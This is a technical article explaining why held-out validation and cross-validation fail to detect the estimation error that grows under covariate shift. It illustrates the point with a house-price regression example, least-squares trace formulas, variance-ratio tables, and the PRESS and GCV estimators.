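# Overfitting that appears when input features shift, and why held-out validation misses it

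## What a held-out score measures

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from features, which are input variables known beforehand. Analysts usually judge a model by its error on cases held out from fitting. That error can be low even when the model will do badly on cases whose features vary more widely.

Suppose an estate agent fits a straight-line model of sale price against floor area, using sales from a single housing estate where nearly every house measures between 95 and 105 square metres. An extra square metre actually adds 3,000 euros to the price, but a few of the larger houses happened to attract keen bidders, so the fitted coefficient is 4,000 euros per square metre. The error hardly matters on the estate, because a house five square metres above the average gets a prediction only 5,000 euros too high, which is small compared with the ordinary scatter of sale prices.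 The agent then uses the model across the whole city, where floor areas run from 40 to 250 square metres. A house 100 square metres above the estate's average gets a prediction 100,000 euros too high.

A square metre adds the same 3,000 euros in the city as on the estate, so the market did not cause the model's failure. If the agent had set aside a fifth of the estate's sales and tested the model on them, the score would have been good, and it would have correctly measured the model's accuracy on the estate.

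### Training, source and target error

The estate's sales come from the source distribution $P$, which supplies the training data and any split of it. The city's houses come from the target distribution $Q$, the distribution of cases on which people will use the model. Each case has features $x$ and an outcome $y$, and $\hat f$ is the fitted model.

Training error is the average squared error over the $n$ cases that went into the fit:

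$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Source error is the expected squared error on a fresh case from the source distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr]$$

Target error is the same expectation for a fresh case from the target distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr]$$

Nobody can compute source or target error exactly, because $P$ and $Q$ are unknown. Held-out error is the average squared error over a held-out split, a part of the source data not used for fitting. Its expected value is the source error.

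Training error is a poor estimate of source error because the fitting procedure has adjusted the model to the training outcomes. Rohlfs (2022), in *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training*, shows this for least-squares regression, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared training errors. The noise in each training outcome enters the formula for the coefficients, so the predictions partly follow that noise, which lowers the training error. Rohlfs calls this advantage "forbidden knowledge", and the model loses it on new cases.

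In a simulation in the same paper, Rohlfs generated an outcome with variance one that depended on 45 features, drew training samples of 80 cases, and fitted regressions on anywhere from one to all 45 features. Error averaged 0.414 on the training cases and 0.802, nearly twice as high, on 10,000 fresh cases from the same population. With 1,000 training cases, the averages were 0.547 and 0.570.

### Random splits and cross-validation

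In a random split, the analyst shuffles the source cases, fits the model on one part and scores it on the other. K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and scoring. The analyst divides the data at random into k equal parts, called folds, and fits the model k times, each time leaving out one fold and scoring the model on it. The cross-validation score is the average over all the left-out cases. Ten folds is a common choice. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each case its own fold. In Rohlfs's simulation with 80 training cases, it gave an average error of 0.804, almost exactly the error on fresh data.

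Held-out scores work because they are averages of independent quantities, and such averages settle close to their expected value. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this holds for a classifier's error if the classifier is fixed before the data are drawn. By the standard inequality Zhao uses, if a classifier is tested on 10,000 held-out cases, the chance that its measured error rate is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. Squared errors have no upper limit, so a few very large ones can make the average settle more slowly, but the principle is the same. Training error has no such guarantee, because it is measured on the same sample used to choose the model.

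This argument holds only if the model is independent of the held-out cases, so the score is sound when the analyst uses it once. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues state the same condition in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and note that practitioners often break it by choosing models based on their test scores. The usual remedy, described in course notes from the University of Edinburgh, is to compare the candidates on a separate validation set and keep the test set out of every choice about the model.

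Even a clean score from a single split belongs to a model fitted on part of the data, while the analyst usually refits on all of it before use. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes a trade-off in which holding out fewer cases makes the two models more similar but the score noisier. K-fold cross-validation reduces the noise by averaging over folds.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that, for least-squares regression, cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error over many training sets from the same population than the error of the analyst's own model. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the training outcomes and the model's fitted values, while the model's true error depends only on its coefficients. When the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, the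 residuals and coefficients are independent given the feature values, so the score and the true error are too. For the estate agent, this means that an unlucky coefficient of 4,000 does not, on average, come with a worse cross-validation score than a lucky one of 3,050.

All of this theory assumes a single distribution. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) state explicitly in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that every observation is an independent draw from one population $P$, and that cross-validation targets the expected loss on a held-out observation from $P$. Their setup does not include the target distribution $Q$.

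Medical researchers make a related distinction between internal and external validation. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), the researchers fitted every preprocessing step inside the training folds. In the main analysis, they scored only a frozen set of finalist models on the holdout, once. Despite these precautions, they call the resulting estimates internal, partly because they had seen the holdout labels during earlier development. They write that confirmation would require data from a new hospital, a new time period or a newly recruited cohort.

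### Covariate shift and concept shift

In a covariate shift, the features are distributed differently in the source and the target, but the distribution of the outcome given the features is the same. Moving from the estate to the city is a covariate shift because floor areas vary more in the city, but a house of a given size sells for the same price in both places.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and outcome. Slides from the University of Central Florida describe a price model trained on houses in Orlando in 2005 and tested on houses in San Francisco in 2020, where a house of 1,450 square feet costs 1.2 million dollars. Even a model that predicted 2005 Orlando prices perfectly would be wrong about the San Francisco prices, because the relation between a house's features and its price has changed.

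Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University write expected loss as two nested averages, which helps to distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. The inner average is over the possible outcomes at a given value of the features, and the outer average is over the distribution of the features. Covariate shift changes only the outer average. The fitted model's expected error on a 200-square-metre house stays the same, but the city contains more such houses. Concept shift changes the inner average, and the source data alone are not enough to determine by how much.

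Terminology in this area is loose. The Florida slides use "covariate shift" as another name for distribution drift in general, though their example is mainly a concept shift, and the Carnegie Mellon notes list the term among several names for much the same thing. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, separates the two cases but calls them generalization across distributions, where the true function stays the same, and generalization across domains, where it changes. The estate agent's problem is an example of a difficulty Rohlfs describes in generalizing across distributions, where new cases may have rare combinations of features whose effects the model did not learn precisely in training.

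### Estimation error and misspecification error

Even a perfect model would have some error, because two houses with identical recorded features can sell for different prices, and no model using only those features can predict the difference. Excess error is the expected squared error above this noise, and it has two parts.

Estimation error comes from fitting noise in a finite sample, as in the agent's estimate of 4,000 euros per square metre. If the straight line is the right form, tens of thousands of sales from the same estate would bring the coefficient close to 3,000. Predictions for large houses across the city would then be accurate too, even though the estate has no large houses. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows if the model is fixed and correctly specified, but it may not if the analyst keeps adding coefficients as more data arrive.

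Misspecification error occurs when the model form cannot express the true relation. Suppose that each extra square metre adds less to the price of a big house than to the price of a small one. A straight line cannot represent this, and more sales from the estate would only determine more exactly which straight line best fits the estate. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) likewise lists insufficient data and incorrect modelling assumptions as separate reasons an algorithm can fail in real applications.

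Without a shift, a held-out score stays fairly reliable even when the model is misspecified. Rohlfs considers a regression that omits a relevant variable. The omission biases a coefficient, but when training and test cases come from the same population, the bias is the same in both, so the model predicts new cases about as well as its source data suggest. Rohlfs leaves aside the case where the populations differ, in which the score can be misleading. For example, a line that fits well between 95 and 105 square metres may be far off at 200. A covariate shift can therefore increase either estimation error or the error from misspecification, and an analyst can't tell which one grew from a high target error alone. More source data would help with estimation error, but not with the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

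### The dispute over the word "overfitting"

Whether the agent's model "overfits" depends on which of two definitions is used, and neither mentions a change of distribution. IEEE's *Overfitting* gives the narrow definition, in which a model overfits when it reproduces its training data closely but performs poorly on new data from the same distribution. *What is overfitting?* (2021), a conference abstract in the philosophy of science, identifies a second concept that authors often confuse with the first. In this second sense, a model overfits if a simpler model would generalize better in the same context.

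Researchers who study benchmarks often use "overfitting" for a different problem, adaptation to a reused test set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that image classifiers lost accuracy on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. It defines test-set overfitting as the gap between test accuracy and accuracy on the underlying distribution, finds no evidence of it, and attributes the loss to a small distribution shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet benchmark. It argues that later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, which should have made them do relatively worse on the new ones, but they did relatively better. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that people use "overfitting" for any unwanted drop in performance, but they too study only test-set reuse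 and exclude distribution shift.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) splits the difference between a model's scores on an old and a new test set into three terms. The adaptivity gap, the only one of the three called overfitting, is the bias from reusing the old test set. The distribution gap is the change in expected loss between the two distributions, and the generalization gap is the chance variation in the new sample.

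Rohlfs, in the regression paper, uses the word "overfitting" more broadly, to include the effects of "specialized training" as well as forbidden knowledge. If one feature varies widely in the training sample and another hardly varies, the model estimates the first feature's coefficient precisely and the second's imprecisely, so it will do worse on test cases that vary more in the second. Rohlfs's derivation draws the training and test samples from one population, so the difference in variation arises by chance. But the imprecise coefficient harms predictions just as much when the new cases vary more because the population has changed.

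The narrow usage is reasonable because a drop in accuracy under shift does not prove overfitting. Concept shift or a wrong model form can cause such a drop even in a model fitted to unlimited data. But "distribution gap" refers to a difference between two expected losses, whatever its cause. Part of that gap can be estimation error, the noise that the model absorbed from its training sample, which the narrow definition was meant to describe. From here on, "overfitting" therefore means estimation error that is already present in the fitted model and that the shift enlarges. Losses from a wrong model form count as misspecification error, and losses from a changed relation between features and outcome count as concept shift.

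## How a variance increase in one feature enlarges error

The estate agent's coefficient was 1,000 euros per square metre too high, and chance alone can easily produce an error of that size. Suppose the agent has 100 sales, with floor areas spread evenly between 95 and 105 square metres, and prices scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 29,000 euros. The typical error of a least-squares slope is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the product of the feature's standard deviation and the square root of the number of cases. Floor area has a standard deviation of 2.9 square metres here, so the typical error is 29,000 / (2.9 × 10), or about 1,000 euros per square metre. If floor areas had varied ten times as widely, the typical error would have been about 100 euros per square metre.

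The spread of floor areas in the source determines how wrong the coefficient is likely to be, and the spread in the target determines how much that error increases the prediction error. With many features, the same reasoning uses matrices but takes only a few steps.

### From training noise to wrong coefficients

The derivation assumes that the linear model is correct, so that every case satisfies

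$$y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ holds the case's $k$ feature values, $\beta$ holds the true coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the features. The shift changes only the distribution of $x$. For now, every feature has mean zero in both source and target, and the model has no intercept.

Let $X$ be the table of training features, with one row for each of the $n$ cases and one column for each feature, and let $Y$ be the list of training outcomes. The least-squares coefficients are

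$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the list of all $n$ training noises. The second expression follows from replacing $Y$ with $X\beta+\varepsilon$. It shows that each estimated coefficient equals the true one plus a weighted sum of the training noises. These sums average zero, so the coefficients are right on average, but in any one sample they are off by some amount. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, start from the same fact: the errors in the coefficients have covariance matrix $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each coefficient's error, and the other entries describe how the errors of two coefficients move together.

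The matrix $X^\top X$ measures how much the training features varied. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one feature's squared values over the training cases, and each off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products of two features' values. The formula uses the inverse of this matrix, so coefficient error is larger when the features varied less in training. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of squares, which is the square of the agent's typical error.

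### The trace formula

For a new case with features $x$, the model's prediction misses the true line by $x^\top(\hat\beta-\beta)$. Squaring this and averaging over the training noise gives

$$\sigma^2\,x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

The number that multiplies $\sigma^2$ is the case's leverage, which measures how far the case lies from the bulk of the training features, relative to how much those features varied in each direction. A training case's leverage lies between zero and one. Rohlfs extends the measure to new cases, where it has no upper limit. Once a new case's leverage exceeds one, error in the estimated coefficients adds more to the expected squared error of its prediction than the noise does.

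The last step is to average over the target distribution. Written out, the leverage is a sum over pairs of features, in which each product $x_ix_j$ is multiplied by the matching entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Averaging over target cases replaces each product with its target average, which is an entry of the target covariance matrix $\Sigma_Q$. The resulting sum equals the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of a matrix product:

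$$\text{excess error} = \sigma^2\,\operatorname{tr}\!\bigl(\Sigma_Q\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\bigr)$$

*Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (Xu and Tibshirani, 2022) states this result in slightly different notation. The result is exact for any given set of training features, and neither the features nor the noise need to be normal. Target error is the excess error plus $\sigma^2$.

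The formula does not include the true coefficients $\beta$. A feature with no effect on the outcome therefore adds as much error as an important one with the same variation, because the model still estimates a coefficient for it, and that coefficient is entirely noise.

The formula assumes constant noise variance, but Rohlfs also derives a version in which the variance differs from case to case. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and its variance is the sum of the training cases' noise variances, each multiplied by the square of that case's weight.

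### Averaging over training samples

The trace formula applies to one training sample. Finding the effect of a shift in general requires averaging $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ over the samples that the source could have produced. If the features are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$, then $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ follows an inverse Wishart distribution, which has mean $\Sigma_P^{-1}/(n-k-1)$ when $n > k+1$.

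If the features are also independent in the source, $\Sigma_P$ has their variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inverting it just inverts each variance, and the trace becomes a sum of variance ratios:

$$\text{average excess error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j$$

The variance ratio $c_j$ is feature $j$'s variance in the target divided by its variance in the source. Without a shift, every ratio is one and the excess error is $\sigma^2k/(n-k-1)$. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a three-line proof of this classical formula.

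The divisor is $n-k-1$ rather than $n$ because chance variation in the features' spread across training samples raises the average error. If a feature happens to have half its usual variance in the training sample, the variance of its coefficient doubles, but if it has one and a half times its usual variance, the coefficient's variance falls by only a third. With many features, some combination of them is likely to have varied unusually little. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, show that for any distribution of the features, the average excess error without a shift is at least $\sigma^2k/n$. If the source features are uncorrelated, the inequality they use also shows that the average excess error under a shift is at least $\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of the variance ratios.

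Real features are rarely Gaussian, and the formula tends to understate the error when they are not. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) proves that without a shift, the average excess error cannot fall below $\sigma^2k/(n-k+1)$ for any feature distribution. With 50 cases and 20 features, that limit is 0.65 times the noise variance, compared with 0.69 for Gaussian features, so the Gaussian error is close to the minimum. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 cases with 50 features in correlated blocks. The theory was accurate for Gaussian and uniform features, but for features from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian, the part of the error due to fresh feature values was well above the theoretical figure. Sudjianto and Burakov likewise find in simulations that the Gaussian formulas understate the error for heavy-tailed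 features in small samples.

Lei and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, there is little room to improve on least squares for shifted data. Suppose the source and target covariance matrices have the same principal directions, meaning the uncorrelated combinations of features along which the data vary, and nothing limits the size of the true coefficients. Then no method whose coefficients are linear in the training outcomes has a worst-case excess error below $\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of the variance ratios, with source variances measured in the training sample. Their bound improves on an earlier one that used $k$ times the smallest ratio in place of the sum. With 19 ratios of 1 and one of 25, the earlier bound would use 20, the same as without a shift, while theirs uses 44.

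### An example with 20 features

A model fitted to $n=50$ training cases with $k=20$ independent Gaussian features and a noise variance of one has an average training error of $1-k/n$, or 0.60, and a source error of $1+20/29$, or 1.69.

If one feature varies more in the target, with a variance ratio of 25, and the other 19 don't change, the ratios add up to 44 and target error is $1+44/29$, or 2.52. The table gives results for several ratios, including those for a model trained on 1,000 cases.

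| Variance ratio of one feature | Sum of all 20 ratios | Target error, n = 50 | Target error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 20 | 1.69 | 1.020 |
| 4 | 23 | 1.79 | 1.023 |
| 25 | 44 | 2.52 | 1.045 |
| 100 | 119 | 5.10 | 1.122 |

A variance ratio is the square of a ratio of standard deviations, so doubling one feature's standard deviation gives a ratio of 4. This hardly affects the error. Multiplying the standard deviation by five gives a ratio of 25, and the excess error more than doubles, from 0.69 to 1.52. Multiplying it by ten makes the target error three times the source error. This can happen even if the feature is unimportant and the distributions of the other 19 features don't change.

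The last column shows that the added error is estimation error. With 1,000 training cases, a ratio of 25 raises error only from 1.020 to 1.045, even though the extra cases come from the same narrow source distribution.

These figures are averages over training samples, and the excess error varies greatly from sample to sample. With 50 cases, normal noise and a ratio of 25, the feature whose variance increased contributes 0.86 to the excess error on average. It contributes less than 0.38 in half of all samples, but more than 3.3 in one sample in twenty. An analyst whose estimated coefficient happens to be close to the true value may see almost no increase in error under a large shift, while another using the same method on the same kind of data sees the error triple.

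### Forbidden knowledge and specialized training

The 20-feature example gives separate figures for Rohlfs's two causes of overfitting: forbidden knowledge of the training noise, and specialized training in the kinds of variation common in the sample.

To isolate forbidden knowledge, Rohlfs compares the training cases with new cases that have the same feature values but fresh noise. In the example, error rises from 0.60 on the training cases to 1.40 on the new ones. The noise that the model absorbed lowered its training error by 0.40 and adds 0.40 to its error on the new cases. Specialized training plays no part in this comparison because the features vary in exactly the same way in both sets.

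When the new cases also have fresh feature values from the source distribution, error rises further, from 1.40 to 1.69. This increase of 0.29 comes from specialized training. By chance, some features or combinations of features varied little in the 50 training cases, so the model estimated their effects poorly, and in new cases they vary more. Rosset and Tibshirani, who make the same division under other names, give a formula for this part in the Gaussian case:

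$$\frac{\sigma^2k}{n}\cdot\frac{k+1}{n-k-1}$$

A covariate shift enlarges the part due to specialized training. It cannot affect the rise from 0.60 to 1.40, which involves only the feature values of the training sample. Xu and Tibshirani's version of the trace formula makes the division explicit by writing target error as the error on fresh outcomes at the training inputs plus a second term:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_Q\bigr)-k\Bigr)$$

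$\hat\Sigma=X^\top X/n$ measures how the features varied in the training sample, so the second term compares the target's variation with the sample's. In the example, this term averages 0.29 without a shift, 1.12 when one feature's variance ratio is 25, and 3.70 when the ratio is 100.

### Correlations that hold only in the source

Error can rise even if no single feature's variance changes. Suppose a model has two features, each with variance one in both source and target. Their correlation is 0.99 in the source and zero in the target. With 50 training cases and a noise variance of one, source error is 1.04 and target error is 3.14.

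The error grows because the difference between the two features varies more in the target than in the source. Suppose both true coefficients are 1 but the fitted ones are 2 and 0. The model's prediction is then wrong by exactly the first feature minus the second. In the source, the two features are nearly equal, so their difference has a variance of only 0.02. The wrong coefficients therefore add almost no error, and this model is hard to distinguish from the true one using the training data. In the target, the difference has a variance of 2, a hundred times as much, so the same coefficients add 2 to the expected squared error.

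The variance of the sum of the two features falls from 3.98 in the source to 2 in the target, a ratio of about 0.5. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated in both distributions, so the formula for independent features applies to them. Their variance ratios add up to 100.5, and dividing by $n-k-1=47$ gives an excess error of 2.14.

Something similar could happen when predicting house prices from floor area and number of rooms. On an estate built to a few standard plans, larger houses nearly always have more rooms, so a model can learn from the sales what a larger house with more rooms is worth, but very little about the separate values of space and rooms. A city also has large lofts with a single room. Comparing each feature's histograms for the estate and the city would not reveal the problem.

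The reverse change does not increase error on average. If the two features are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.99 in the target, target error is still 1.04. When the source features are uncorrelated, the trace depends only on the target's variances, which are unchanged.

*Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) cites the textbook view that collinearity, meaning strong correlation among features, generally does not harm predictive performance if it is the same in the development and validation data. It adds that a change in collinearity between the two datasets can harm performance and is difficult to deal with.

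In the two-feature example, more data would solve the problem. With 1,000 training cases, target error falls to 1.10 because the small differences between the features add up to enough information. This depends on the linear model being correct. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) show that if the true relation departs slightly from a straight line, by at most $\delta$ for any case, the error in the slope coefficients can be as large as $\delta/\gamma$ even with unlimited data. Here $\gamma^2$ is the smallest variance in the source of any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights sum to one. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, $\gamma^2$ is 0.01, so the error in the coefficients can be ten times the departure.

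If the two features are always equal in the source, the data contain no information about their separate effects. Mourtada describes the general problem. When the feature distribution puts some probability on a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, all the training cases may fall within it. No method can then estimate the part of the coefficients perpendicular to that subspace, so the worst-case excess error is infinite.

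### When the averages move as well

So far every feature has had mean zero in both distributions, but the city's houses are also larger on average than the estate's. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give an approximation for least squares with an intercept that holds when the training sample is large:

$$\text{excess error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl[1+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{-1}\bigr)+(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_Q-\mu_P)\Bigr]$$

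The 1 is the error from estimating the intercept. The trace generalizes the sum of variance ratios to correlated features. The last term is the squared distance between the source mean $\mu_P$ and the target mean $\mu_Q$, measured relative to the source's variation, so a shift in the mean increases error most in the directions where the training data varied least.

For the agent's model, suppose floor areas in the city are spread evenly between 40 and 250 square metres. This range is 21 times as wide as the estate's, so the variance ratio is 441. The average house is 45 square metres larger than on the estate, which adds 243. The bracket comes to 685, so with 100 sales the excess error is 6.85 times the noise variance. On the estate, the bracket is 2 and the excess error is 0.02 times the noise variance. The typical error due to the coefficients rises from about €4,000 on the estate to about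 €76,000 in the city.

### When a shift lowers error

A variance ratio below one reduces the excess error, because an error in a feature's coefficient affects predictions less when the feature varies less. In the 20-feature example with 50 cases, halving every feature's standard deviation makes each variance ratio 0.25 and lowers target error from 1.69 to 1.17. Held-out error measured on the source would then overestimate target error.

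A change in one feature's variance can raise error much more than it can lower it. If one feature stops varying in the target, its ratio falls from one to zero and error falls only from 1.69 to 1.66, whereas an increase in its variance can raise error without limit. When some features vary more and others less, error depends on the average ratio, so one large increase can outweigh many decreases. If 19 features lose half their variance and the last has a ratio of 25, target error is 2.19, well above the source error.

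In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) study linear models that fit noisy training outcomes exactly. They find that the ratio of target to source variance also scales each feature's contribution to the error in these models. They call shifts that lower error "beneficial" and those that raise it "malignant". In their experiments on image data, blurring the test images lowered error, while adding noise to them raised it.

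The same gain appears if the target stays fixed and the source varies more. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) calls this a "free-lunch" covariate shift. In its setting, if the source data vary more than the target by the same factor in every direction, the variance part of the error falls by that factor and the bias does not change. The estate agent would benefit similarly from training on 100 sales from across the city and using the model on the estate. By Hou and Zheng's approximation, the excess error on the estate would be about 0.016 times the noise variance, slightly less than the 0.02 from training on 100 of the estate's own sales.

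## Why cross-validation does not register the change

Ten-fold cross-validation gives the 20-feature model an average score of about 1.83. This score is the same whether one feature's variance ratio is 1, 25 or 100, but target error rises from 1.69 to 2.52 to 5.10. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, makes the general point that cross-validation will not reveal how a model performs under shifts that its developer did not foresee and include in the evaluation data. Lyle's example is a hospital that replaces an imaging device.

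### The target covariance never enters

In each round of ten-fold cross-validation with 50 cases, the analyst fits the model on 45 cases and scores it on the other five. All 50 come from the source. The average excess error on the five therefore follows from the trace formula with the source covariance $\Sigma_P$ in place of the target covariance $\Sigma_Q$. For Gaussian features it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{45-20-1}\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_P\Sigma_P^{-1}\bigr)=\frac{20}{24}\,\sigma^2$$

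With a noise variance of one, the expected score is 1.83 in every fold.

A covariate shift breaks one step in Rosset and Tibshirani's proof for the unshifted case. They first separate the average over training features from the average over test features, which requires only that the two sets are independent. They then replace the test average with the training average, which requires that the two sets have the same distribution. This replacement is always valid in cross-validation, because the left-out cases and the training cases share a distribution, but it is not valid for target cases, whose features follow a different one.

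The source covariance also cancels, so the score contains no information about how widely the features varied in training. For least squares, this holds in every sample. Bates and colleagues prove that adding any linear combination of the features to the outcomes leaves the cross-validation score unchanged. Stretching a feature does not change the score either, because its coefficient shrinks to compensate.

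Suppose a second estate agent has 100 sales with floor areas between 70 and 130 square metres. Each house lies six times as far from the average floor area as its counterpart on the first estate, and its price has the same noise. The second agent's coefficient is then too high by only 167 euros per square metre, so the prediction for a house 100 square metres above the average is about 17,000 euros too high, compared with 100,000 for the first agent. If both agents use the same folds, their cross-validation scores are identical.

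As Hou and Xia (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, a function can be close to the true one on average over the source features but not over the target features.

Xu and Tibshirani simulated a case in which only the spread of the features changed. They fitted the lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to zero, to 100 cases with 50 features. Cross-validation predicted the test error well without the shift, but significantly less accurately with it. In further simulations, they shifted the features' averages in linear and logistic models, and also increased the features' spread in the linear ones. The average gap between the cross-validation score and the test error ranged from 45 to 77 per cent of the test error.

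### More folds, repeats and larger held-out splits

The score of 1.83 is higher than the source error of 1.69 because each fold's model trains on only 45 cases. With more folds, each model trains on closer to 50.

| Folds | Cases in each fit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.83 |
| 50 (leave-one-out) | 49 | 1.71 |

As the number of folds increases, the scores approach 1.69 whatever the target is. With few folds, a score can match or exceed the target error by accident. At a variance ratio of 4, the target error is 1.79, and the small training sets in ten-fold cross-validation happen to add slightly more error than the shift does. An analyst who used ten folds and later measured the target error might wrongly conclude that cross-validation had allowed for the shift.

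Repeating cross-validation with new random partitions and averaging the results makes the score depend less on any one partition, but the average still estimates source error. The number of folds also affects the score's precision. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) prove in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that with many folds, cross-validation cannot match the precision of a separate validation set as large as the whole sample, because the errors in different folds depend on one another. They too are concerned with estimating error under the distribution that produced the sample.

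Bates and colleagues propose a version of nested cross-validation that corrects the confidence interval around the score. The usual interval treats the errors on different cases as independent, although every case is used for both training and testing. In one of their simulations, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, the usual intervals were meant to miss the true error, which is the fitted model's error on new source cases, 10 per cent of the time. They missed it 31 per cent of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Even a correct interval for that error can exclude the target error. Many analysts also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a scheme that tunes a model's settings in an inner loop and scores the model in an outer one. This scheme removes the bias from tuning and scoring on the same cases, but both loops use source data.

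A larger held-out split makes the estimate of source error more precise but does not account for the shift in inputs. For a model with a source error of 1.69, a split of 100 cases gives a score with a standard error of about 0.24, and a split of 10,000 cases reduces this to 0.024. An analyst with 10,000 cases can be very confident in a figure near 1.69, even if the model's target error is 2.52.

Source data collected over a long time may come from several distributions. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) bounds the excess risk in deployment when ordinary cross-validation, which weights all folds equally, is used on such drifting data. The bounds assume that a fitted model approaches the best model for the mixture of periods in its training data. Varied source data may include some of the variation in the target data, but an analyst cannot tell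 how much without knowing something about the target. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), uses that knowledge by multiplying the loss on each held-out case by that case's importance weight.

### The leave-one-out shortcut

Leave-one-out cross-validation seems to require a separate fit for every case, but for least squares a single fit is enough. The statistician David Allen showed this in the 1970s with PRESS, the predicted residual error sum of squares:

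$$\text{PRESS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value from the model trained on all $n$ cases, and $h_i$ is the leverage of case $i$. Each term is the squared error on case $i$ of a model trained on the other $n-1$ cases. Dividing PRESS by $n$ gives the leave-one-out score.

A case with high leverage pulls the fitted model towards its own outcome, which makes its residual too small. Dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ corrects this. In the 20-feature example the average leverage is 0.4, and a case with that leverage has a residual 60 per cent as large as its leave-one-out error.

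Rosset and Tibshirani show that if the linear model is correct, the leave-one-out score for a given set of training features has the expected value

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1-h_i}$$

Apart from the noise variance, the formula contains only the leverages of the training cases. On the first agent's estate, the largest and smallest houses have a leverage of about 0.04, so PRESS enlarges their residuals by about 4 per cent and the others by less. A 200-square-metre house in the city has a leverage of about 12 relative to the same data, so error in the fitted line adds about 12 times the noise variance to the expected squared error of the prediction for that house. No sale on the estate could reveal an error of that size.

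Rohlfs describes PRESS as informative only for the average out-of-sample case. PRESS corrects for overfitting when new cases resemble the training cases, but it does not identify which new cases will have larger errors or accurately predict performance on unusual test samples.

### Generalized cross-validation

Generalized cross-validation, or GCV, simplifies PRESS by giving every case the average leverage. For least squares, the average is $k/n$, and the score becomes

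$$\text{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-k/n)^2}$$

In the example, this is 0.60 divided by 0.36, or 1.67, close to the source error of 1.69. A slightly larger multiplier, from a criterion that John Tukey studied in 1967, gives exactly 1.69 on average when the features are Gaussian.

Analysts often use GCV to tune ridge regression, which minimises the average squared training error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which reduces the effect of noise but also removes part of the true signal. GCV again multiplies the training error by a factor computed from the training features and $\lambda$.

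Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* why, without a shift, multiplying the training error by a single factor is enough to estimate the source error. When the sample and the number of features are both large, each error consists of a term that depends on the true coefficients and a term that depends on the noise. Both terms are larger in the source error by the same factor, so an analyst can scale up the total training error without knowing how much of it is signal and how much is noise.

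A change in the features' covariance alters the two terms of the target error by different factors, while the training error stays the same. The analyst would then need to know the coefficients and the noise level separately to find the target error. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that training error is in general proportional to target error only when the source and target covariances match, so a generalized cross-validation (GCV) estimator exists only in that case. When training cases are correlated, they also require the noise to be correlated in the same way as the features.

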